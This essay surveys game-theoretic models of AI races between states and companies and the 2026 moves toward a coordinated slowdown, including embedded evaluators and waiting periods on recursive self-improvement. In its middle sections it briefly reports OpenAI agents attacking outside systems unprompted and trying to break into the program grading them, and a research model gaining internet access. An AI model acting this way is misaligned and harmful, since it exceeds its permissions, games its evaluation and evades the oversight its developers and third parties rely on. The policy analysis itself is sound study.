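The same product can be harmless in one use and part of a dilemma in another. A teenager who uses AI to learn the guitar harms no one, but one who uses it to get better grades may push a classmate down the ranking for a university place, which gives the classmate a reason to use it too. Asking people how much money they would want for giving up AI cannot separate these cases, because people who were asked the same question about TikTok valued it at $55. Researchers would also have to ask what people would pay for everyone to give up AI. They came close in the study of parents, but asked only whether parents would prefer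 that no students use AI, not how much that would be worth to them.

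## Rivalry between states, 2018 to 2026

Governments can harm each other without meaning to, much as students do when they use AI to keep up with their classmates. When a country arms to make itself safer, its neighbours become less safe and may arm too, which can leave them all in more danger than before. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.

### The security dilemma

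The American political scientist Robert Jervis wrote the best-known account of the security dilemma in 1978. A country that only wants to defend itself may buy tanks, but its neighbour can't tell what the tanks are for. Jervis thought the problem was worst when attacking is easier than defending and the means of attack and defence look alike. AI seems to meet the second condition. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own networks or break into someone else's.

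A country in a prisoner's dilemma races because it wants the advantage, whereas a country in a security dilemma may not want one and races only because it can't be sure about its rival. Jervis compared the security dilemma to a stag hunt for this reason.

AI could make it harder for rivals to reassure each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that governments can count planes and missiles but have no reliable way to measure a rival's AI. Two governments could each believe they would win a war. Either might also fear that an intelligence explosion was about to give the other a permanent advantage, and be tempted to strike before that happened.

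Talk of a race can add to these fears. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treated such talk as a danger separate from any actual race. If officials in one country describe AI as a race, they have a reason to spend more and take less care, and officials in the other country may see the spending as proof that the race is real. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s worked in a similar way. Contributors to a later series of Cambridge University essays agreed that describing AI as a race can become self-fulfilling whether or not the description is accurate, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

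The warning is plausible but hard to test, because governments that talk about a race may already be in one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves thought the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as China's announcement that it aimed to lead the world in AI.

### The case for keeping a lead

Many people think the United States should try to stay ahead in AI, whatever the competition is called. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him calling hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He reasoned that any government convinced enough of AI's power to worry about safety would also see what it could lose by coming second.

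Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published that May, makes a fuller case, arguing that dictatorships have always needed people to watch and arrest other people, and that powerful AI could remove this limit on repression. If so, it matters a great deal which government has the best systems. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls on advanced chips and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. The paper cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry.

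Anthropic also argues that an American lead would make AI safer. If Chinese companies were close behind, American ones would feel more pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments might be reluctant to regulate. A country that is well ahead can wait, and it can negotiate about safety from a stronger position. Anthropic adds that Chinese companies take fewer precautions. In 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety evaluations. In one US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

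This is a serious argument, and someone could accept it while wishing that nobody was racing. But its evidence about safety is narrower than its conclusion. A model's refusal of malicious requests does not show that its developer could control a superintelligent system, and no company has shown that it can. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

A lead in AI development helps with safety only if the leading country uses the extra time to work on safety, and the lead doesn't last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of a leading and a following country, defines catch-up time as the number of months the leader could stop development completely and still be ahead. In the model, knowledge leaks to the follower and closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month. If that fraction is a tenth, half of the lead is gone in about seven months, even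 if the follower discovers nothing on its own. The model also assumes that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's speed. Once the follower's systems become dangerous, the follower can cause a catastrophe however careful the leader has been.

The security dilemma also applies to a lead in AI. Anthropic wants democracies to be far enough ahead to get favourable terms from authoritarian states. The Chinese government presumably fears having to accept such terms, so a longer American lead gives it more reason to hurry.

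### When catching up raises the risk

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe asked in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) whether a race becomes more dangerous when the state that is behind catches up. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

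When the state that is behind catches up, the danger can rise or fall, depending on how hostile the two states are and how far apart they were. If they are only moderately hostile, or the state behind is too far back to win even by taking risks, it waits, and catching up raises the danger. If they are very hostile and it is only a little way behind, it gambles on a reckless deployment because that is its best chance of winning. Catching up then makes everyone safer, because that state can hope to win without gambling.

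A small lead over a bitter rival may therefore be worse than no lead. Export controls could reduce the danger if they left China too far behind to compete, but increase it if they left China close behind and desperate. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The model cannot show whether that lead is large enough to reduce the danger, because its measure of knowledge doesn't translate into months.

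Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are usually more dangerous when a small performance advantage is likely to decide the winner. They also found that, as in the 2013 race model, learning about a rival's capabilities can raise or lower the risk, depending on how close the race turns out to be.

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain that might prevent a race. The state that is behind gives up one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with civil nuclear power. The deal needs no outside enforcer, because each state loses the benefits if it breaks the deal. But when being first is worth a lot, the bargain works only if the gap between the states is neither too large nor too small.

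### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a simpler model at RAND, where Flood and Dresher had first tried out the game. Two identical countries choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and racing. Exactly one of them will build it. That country gets A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the slower one wins with probability x, less than a half. If either country races, both lose c, which stands for the harm from catastrophes such as a war or losing control of the system.

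Racing against a country that is holding back pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is a country's average gain from improving its chance of coming first. If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2, the gain is 1.8.

| Shared cost, c | Racing alone (T) | Both hold back (R) | Both race (P) | Holding back alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 7 | 6 | 4.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 5.8 | 7 | 4 | 2.2 | Stag hunt |

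With these numbers, a country that expects its rival to race gains 1.8 by racing too, however high the cost c. This follows from the assumption that the second racer adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. If the second racer added more than 1.8 to the cost, it would do better to stay out.

They also let the countries choose again in every round until someone builds AGI. Restraint can survive even in a prisoner's dilemma if both countries hold back until one of them races, and then both race for good. In the first row of the table, if we ignore any income earned along the way, a country that breaks the agreement races alone for one round, which is worth 1.8 times the chance that AGI arrives in that round. After that, it faces the loss of 1 that restraint would have avoided. Breaking the agreement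 is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving before the other side can respond is above about 56 percent.

This gives governments a reason to act early and to detect cheating fast. If breaches could be detected within a month, a government would have little to gain by cheating until AGI seemed a few weeks away, but if detection took two years, cheating would become tempting much sooner.

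### A race that defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main assumptions of people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. These are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman try to show that these assumptions are reasons not to race.

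If so, they argue, an American project would be an intolerable threat to China and Russia, because it could make their nuclear weapons useless. China and Russia might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. A system that could defeat a nuclear power could also defeat the country that built it, if that country lost control of the system. And whoever controlled such a system at home could overpower every court and parliament, so an American victory might end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

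Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back a dominant strategy, but their text describes a stag hunt.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it is more than 11 percent confident that its rival will. They therefore think an agreement could work even if verification is far from perfect.

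They also give an example in which racing makes sense. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It also thinks that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, and it considers that outcome just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will then build one, because 10 percent is less than 20. But if an agreement with inspections cut the chance of China building one to 5 percent, the same government would not build one.

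The argument works well against someone who thinks victory would bring total dominance and fears only defeat. It is weaker against a government that wants dominance for its own sake, because such a government could value racing alone at more than 10. The danger to democracy may not trouble the few people who expect to control the system, and China's leaders have no liberal democracy to lose. The argument also doesn't apply to people who expect AI to bring a large advantage but not a decisive one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. In that case, the rival has less reason to start a war, but the winner also has less to gain.

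### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be before two selfish states stopped racing. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its system, both get −C. A winner that held back always keeps control, but one that raced keeps it only with probability s. The paper sets s at 0.85, a rough estimate based on surveys of AI researchers, which gives a winner that raced a 15 percent risk of losing control.

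Racing improves a state's odds of winning by a factor of e^k, where k = (1 − s)/σ, and σ measures how much luck there is in the race. For two equally capable states, the thresholds are:

Each holds back if the other does when C ≥ W(1 − e^(−k))/(2(1 − s)) − 1

Each holds back even if the other races when C ≥ sW(e^k − 1)/(2(1 − s)) − 1

Suppose W is 1, so that losing is worth nothing, and σ is 0.1. A state that races alone then raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9.

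| Harm from catastrophe, C | Racing alone (T) | Both hold back (R) | Both race (P) | Holding back alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.50 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | None: holding back is dominant |

The government in the first row thinks the difference between defeat and catastrophe is as large as the difference between victory and defeat. Anyone who thinks human extinction is much worse than living under a rival's power would put C higher, and many people would put it above 8.9. Both thresholds fall if losing is less bad, to about 0.8 and 5.9 if W is 0.7.

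The result changes if one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both hold back or both race. Once C is above about 1.4, the leading state holds back whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The state that is behind keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, much like the gambler in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model. Above 3.6 both hold back without needing to trust each other, whereas equally matched states would need trust until C reached 8.9. A clear lead therefore makes restraint harder to start but easier to keep, which gives some support to people who want one state to have such a lead.

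Under the paper's "moratorium", states that hold back still compete, and one of them eventually builds a perfectly safe superintelligence, so the moratorium is milder than the word suggests. If research during a pause failed to make the technology safe, holding back would be worth less than it is in the model. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations somebody always builds it.

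They argue that governments' estimates of C are rising and cite polls, open letters and official steps such as President Biden's 2023 order requiring AI developers to share safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Public alarm has grown, but a government can share its citizens' fears and still think its rival is the greater danger.

### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, released in September, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) dropped the finishing line. The two players are companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China. Each player chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full sprint. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, g, which is slower than a sprint. There is no danger while the most capable system stays within what safety researchers can handle. Beyond that point,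 a disaster can happen at any time, and it permanently ends both players' profits.

Each player's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at a smaller rate β. If both stay level with safety knowledge, they grow more slowly but run no risk. They both do better this way than by racing forever if

effective rate of disaster > (1 − g)(α − β)

If α is 0.3, β is 0.2 and g is half of full speed, the right side is 0.05, or roughly a 5 percent chance of disaster a year. Below that rate the players are in deadlock. Restraint can be better for both players without being stable, so Fudenberg and Koh also worked out which strategies are equilibria. Racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low. When the danger is moderate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and when it is high, racing forever no longer is. Faster safety research and more patient players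 favour pacing.

Restraint is possible in the model because the players can respond to each other's moves. If one speeds ahead, the other can catch up, and both are in more danger. Secrecy weakens this restraint because a player that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies start to race once there are too many of them. The researchers found that a company can gain by making a believable commitment to go slower, because its rivals then feel less pressure and slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. They also found that when competitors are few, giving each one more resources can make the race safer, because each then has enough for both speed and safety. If states behave in the same way, denying chips to a rival could leave it with fewer resources for safety.

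### Where the models disagree

The models reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about the danger and about second place.

| Model | Where the danger comes from | What second place is worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Any racer; a second one adds nothing | Less than first place | Racing is always the best reply to a racer |
| Katzke and Futerman | War, loss of control, or the winner's power at home | Little more than destruction | Both would hold back if they trusted each other |
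| Roussel and colleagues | Only the winner's carelessness | Depends on the winner's advantage | Both hold back without trust if a catastrophe is bad enough |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The most capable system, while it is ahead of safety knowledge | Lower but continuing profits | Both may hold back if each can see and answer the other's moves |

The chance of losing control matters in all of these models, but how one country's choice changes that chance matters almost as much. In the RAND model, a country has no reason to stay out of a race, because staying out does not make the world safer. In the moratorium model, a careful country sometimes wins, and then there is no disaster. If C is 10, that possibility is enough to make a country hold back against a reckless rival.

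Which assumption is more accurate depends on the technology. If the first superintelligence quickly becomes dominant, only the winner's care matters, as Roussel and colleagues assume. If several countries can build dangerous systems one after another, each new system adds to the danger, and none of these models fully accounts for that. A country that held back would then remove one source of risk but still face the others.

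How bad it is for a state to come second in AI depends partly on what governments do. Losing would be less frightening if the leading state promised to share the benefits of AI and gave its rival some reason to believe it, and more frightening if it promised lasting military superiority. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Amodei hoped that democracies could use such superiority to bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

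### What the United States and China want

In all the two-player models, both players want the same prize, but it is not clear that the United States and China do. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that America was leading China and would continue to. But leading in AI can mean selling the most chips, having the best products or building the first superintelligence. A government could stop racing to build superintelligence and still compete hard on chips and products.

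China's official plans emphasize spreading AI through the economy. Its AI+ Initiative promotes using AI across industry and government, and Abraham and colleagues suggest China may care more about adoption than building the most advanced models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and warns the United States against provoking it. Chinese companies are less restrained. In 2025 Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

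It is hard to tell whether the Chinese government is holding back by choice or lacks the chips to go faster. Anthropic reports that executives of leading Chinese AI companies say a shortage of computing power is a main obstacle. If China got more chips and still put adoption first, that would be much better evidence of what its government wants.

In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that he saw little sign of an arms control agreement between the two countries. In September they agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which could prevent an accidental war, for instance by letting one government explain that an AI system had acted without orders. The hotline addresses the fear in the security dilemma, but it doesn't require either government to slow down, so agreeing to it is weak evidence that either would.

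In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Chinese leaders who believe this have a reason to want an agreement, but they could also conclude that it would be reckless to let the Americans reach an intelligence explosion first, as Aschenbrenner concluded about China. Party journal essays and presidential slogans are not policy, so they can't show what the two governments would accept in a negotiation.

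### Whether either could verify restraint

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification. Training the most capable models takes huge data centres, which satellites can see. Inspectors could also rely on whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices built into the chips. The difficulty they take most seriously is that inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a country is complying without learning its military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described this problem in their work on why arms control is so rare. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants faced a related problem in 1946, because the same plants could make material for power stations or bombs.

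Inspection is easiest when a forbidden activity looks different from permitted ones and takes place away from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both. That is doubtful now, because the companies closest to building such a system train general-purpose models and sell them to millions of customers. A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but not whether its chips are running a model for customers or training a new one. Katzke and Futerman also admit that their argument would weaken if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with far less computing power. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert essays from Perry World House and RAND, includes the view that traditional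 arms control is a poor fit for AGI.

The more dangerous governments think racing is, the less reliable verification has to be. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, with equally capable states and a C of 2, each state would need to be 79 percent confident that the other was holding back. At a C of 5, 20 percent would be enough, and inspectors might provide that much confidence even if they missed a good deal of cheating. Research that convinced both governments of the danger could therefore make a treaty possible before there were better ways to inspect data centres. Evidence that the danger was small would make a treaty harder to reach, and more accurate inspections would not help if neither government wanted one.

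## AI companies ask for a coordinated slowdown, June to December 2026

A handful of AI companies in democratic countries should find it easier to agree on a slower pace than the American and Chinese governments would. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone. In June, the company's Anthropic Institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, reports that the Institute did not say AI had reached that point, but warned that AI was already speeding up AI development at an alarming pace. The Institute ended the essay with a call for a slowdown and discussed a coordinated pause that the parties could verify.

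In a comment on Amodei's later essay, Stephen Downes quotes Anthropic's reason for not stopping by itself. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider public deliberation it thought was missing.

The same month, Amodei asked for rules that would bind every company. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes his proposal for mandatory tests of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The proposal went further than President Trump's executive order on AI. As Axios expected, critics accused Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

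### A request for tools

The employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, says that companies, governments and society "may need the option to buy time", and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for doing so. It does not ask anyone to slow down. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. But employees' signatures do not commit their companies, and the statement did not change what the companies stood to gain by racing or how much they could see of each other's work.

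The signatories did learn something about each other from the statement. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" that the companies may need to coordinate. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge can be enough to solve a stag hunt, but not a prisoner's dilemma. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

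The statement makes three independent claims: that automated research may speed up AI beyond anyone's ability to control it, that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together.

The evidence that AI is speeding up its own development has grown since July. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This leaves less time to notice a loss of control coming, though it is not yet one itself. The claim that competition keeps companies from slowing down is harder to test, because a company that simply didn't want to slow down would behave the same way. The claim that governments need tools for slowing AI down is the easiest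 to accept. Even someone who thinks the danger is small could want such tools, since developing them costs little compared with the harm they might prevent.

### Amodei's three steps

On September 12, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for an actual slowdown for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its successors. Second, a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to break into the program grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of harm.

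He also thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense, because models at that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious extent. He thought researchers would have learned as little from them as psychologists would from experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models about what can go wrong, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the companies would gain more from holding back together now than they would have in 2023. The race could then have changed from a deadlock, in which nobody wanted a general pause, into a social dilemma, even if the companies wanted to win just as much as before.

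Anthropic committed itself only to the first of the three steps in his plan, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two depend on rival companies and on governments.

His rivals responded the same day. In a reply quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed within hours.

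The companies gave up nothing by agreeing, but Anthropic and OpenAI went further. Anthropic arranged for METR to assess its models and safety practices in October, and OpenAI named four outside organisations in November. This resembles the cooperative half of tit-for-tat. However, a company can let evaluators in without slowing down, so neither had to risk its position in the race.

### Evaluators inside the companies

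In Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, so they could see the training runs and unreleased models that rivals can't. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. He considers these evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

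The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the comparison between METR and bank supervisors fails. He argues that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties on the bank, whereas METR cannot penalise Anthropic.

Whether an agreement needs penalties as well as evaluators depends on the game. In the payoff table from *Against racing to AGI*, a company that breaks an agreement gets 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. If evaluators catch half of all violations, the penalty must be more than 2 to deter cheating. Without a penalty, the rival could still start racing once evaluators report the violation, but the cheater may already have the lead it wanted. In a stag hunt, evaluators can keep companies to the agreement without penalties.

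Evaluators also have to publish enough for rivals to learn whether a company is holding back. A good example is METR's figure for how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work, which nobody could have found by testing a finished product. But a rival could respond to such a figure by hurrying, as teams in the 2013 race model sometimes do.

### OpenAI's pause and two voluntary agreements

OpenAI went further than anyone had asked it to. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. From September 20 to October 1 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. When it resumed, it cut its frontier training off from the live internet. It now has a central system that, within 35 seconds of an order to halt, can stop a training job's model from producing output.

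This was real restraint, but OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. A company whose models escape from its tests may have to pay for the damage, and it can't trust the test results. OpenAI did not ask its rivals to pause in return, and eleven days is short in a race whose leaders are often months apart. The pause therefore shows that a leading company can stop briefly when it is worried about its own systems, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a company would stop to reduce a danger that its rivals were also creating.

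Two agreements followed that autumn. One was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated September 29. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. It is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law, but the US government's support makes companies more likely to expect each other to take these steps.

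On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to warn each other about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The warnings would reveal some dangerous conduct, though mostly after something had gone wrong. The call sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk, so the signatories give up very little. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. If a slowdown had the same signatories, a company that joined would still have to worry about Google and Meta, two of its largest rivals.

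### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to produce less, because customers then pay more or go without. An agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to delay their next models would look very similar, whatever their motive. Felstead warned in June that antitrust law might prevent the pause that Anthropic had suggested. Amodei conceded in September that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging".

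The companies could ask for an exemption, but *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls that request "a ruse". Some suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to agree to delay a dangerous model could also agree to delay a cheap one that threatens their profits, and outsiders would have trouble telling which they had done.

A government can avoid the problem by ordering the delay itself. Companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement, and the law also binds companies that would have refused to make one. Olson drew the same distinction between rival firms that agree to sell less and firms that lobby for a tariff. In November Amodei turned from coordination between companies to legislation.

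### Five principles and a waiting period

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, proposed five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. The other two principles were a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a more general power to regulate the pace of frontier development.

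Risk reports, tests and evaluators would make the companies' conduct visible. The speed limit would prevent one way of pulling ahead, and Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a company from selling or internally using a model that poses an unacceptable risk. A company that cut corners could then be barred from using or selling the model it had hoped to win with. None of the year's statements and voluntary agreements had changed the payoffs in this way.

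Under the speed limit, a company that has trained a frontier model much more capable than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to allow ordinary uses of AI in research, such as writing code that filters data, but prevent a chain of models from building each other without human intervention or understanding. Embedded evaluators should be able to check compliance fairly easily, since they could see which models the company's researchers were using.

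Anthropic has started to follow parts of this framework on its own. When one of its models advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on more capable ones. It also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

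### How much time Anthropic's steps buy

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate how much these measures would delay two milestones if companies kept to them until they reached superintelligence. The figures are medians of very wide ranges.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
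|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, the delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it looks like the larger sacrifice. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic continued the rest of its research.

By contrast, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both may be right, because Amodei was describing Anthropic's commercial loss and Lifland was estimating how much later dangerous AI would arrive. The loss could be large even if the delay slows AI down very little. Lifland's estimate also leaves out the benefit of the security repairs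 that Anthropic's staff made during the delay.

The 14-day wait probably slows Anthropic less than it seems to, because its researchers can keep using the previous model and lose only the extra speed that the new one would have added. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if we are six generations of models away from losing control, six waits of 14 days would gain humanity 84 days. He objects most to Anthropic's unwillingness to adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too, because he thinks a company that might destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so.

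One would expect that unwillingness in a social dilemma. Suppose there are five leading companies, and each day that one of them waits makes all five safer by the same amount. Suppose also that a company's loss from waiting one more day starts at zero and rises steadily. A company that considers only its own interests will then wait a fifth as long as is best for the group. If 60 to 90 days would be best for the group, each company would choose 12 to 18 days by itself. Anthropic's 14 days falls in that range, but this is weak evidence, because the company calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it. It could also have chosen a short wait because it thinks the danger is still some way off.

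So far, the companies have shown that they can accept delays of days or weeks, but none has accepted a delay long enough to be sure of losing its place. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and plans then to use its lead to do safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, Anthropic may have risked its whole lead by delaying pretraining for six weeks, unless the rest of its research kept it in front. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, which it had sold to the public earlier in November, rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the measures, though share prices move for many reasons.

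### Should one company stop anyway?

In the autumn, Scott Alexander, who wrote *Meditations on Moloch*, started an argument about whether careful companies should stop without waiting for anyone else. He called this strategy SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and opposed it. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his reasoning. Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. If the careful companies have already stopped and their most worried employees have resigned, he argues, careless companies will build superintelligence. He therefore wants to keep a second plan open, in which the careful companies race ahead, pause just before AI becomes very dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe.

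Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this plan is equivalent to open nationalism about AI, because in both cases people conclude that they are the good ones and so must win the AI race. Buterin's test is whether the world would be better if everybody behaved this way. It would not, because any company or country can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all act on that belief, they all race. This fairly describes how well-meaning people can end up in a social dilemma. But the test is no guide for a company whose rivals fail it, which is the situation Alexander was worried about.

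Amodei also argues for staying in the race because Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This changes the payoffs by making it harder for a careless company to hire. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety.

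Amodei's admission also weakens Anthropic's June argument that stopping alone would only change who leads. If the leader speeds up everyone else, the others should slow down at least a little when the leader stops.

A company could also stop for a limited time to see whether the others follow. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading company stop its research on new capabilities, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if its rivals don't pause. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much simpler than negotiating a definition with everyone.

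In the earlier example of five companies, it could be worthwhile for one company to stop first. When all five race, each ends the year at −7, and a company that stops alone ends at −8. If these losses build up evenly over the year, a company that stops alone for one month loses about 0.08 more than if it had kept racing. If the others then join it for the remaining eleven months, it gains about 6.4. Stopping for a month is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the others will join is more than about 1.3 percent. That chance would have to be much higher if a company that lost a month could never catch up.

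At the end of the month, the company has to decide whether its rivals have really paused, which is difficult because they have a reason to pretend. Irving himself warns that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence, so persuading one to make a conditional pause is not necessarily easier than persuading it to stop outright. Evaluators embedded at several companies would make the decision easier, because they could report which ones had stopped.

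### Is pacing a way to protect the leaders?

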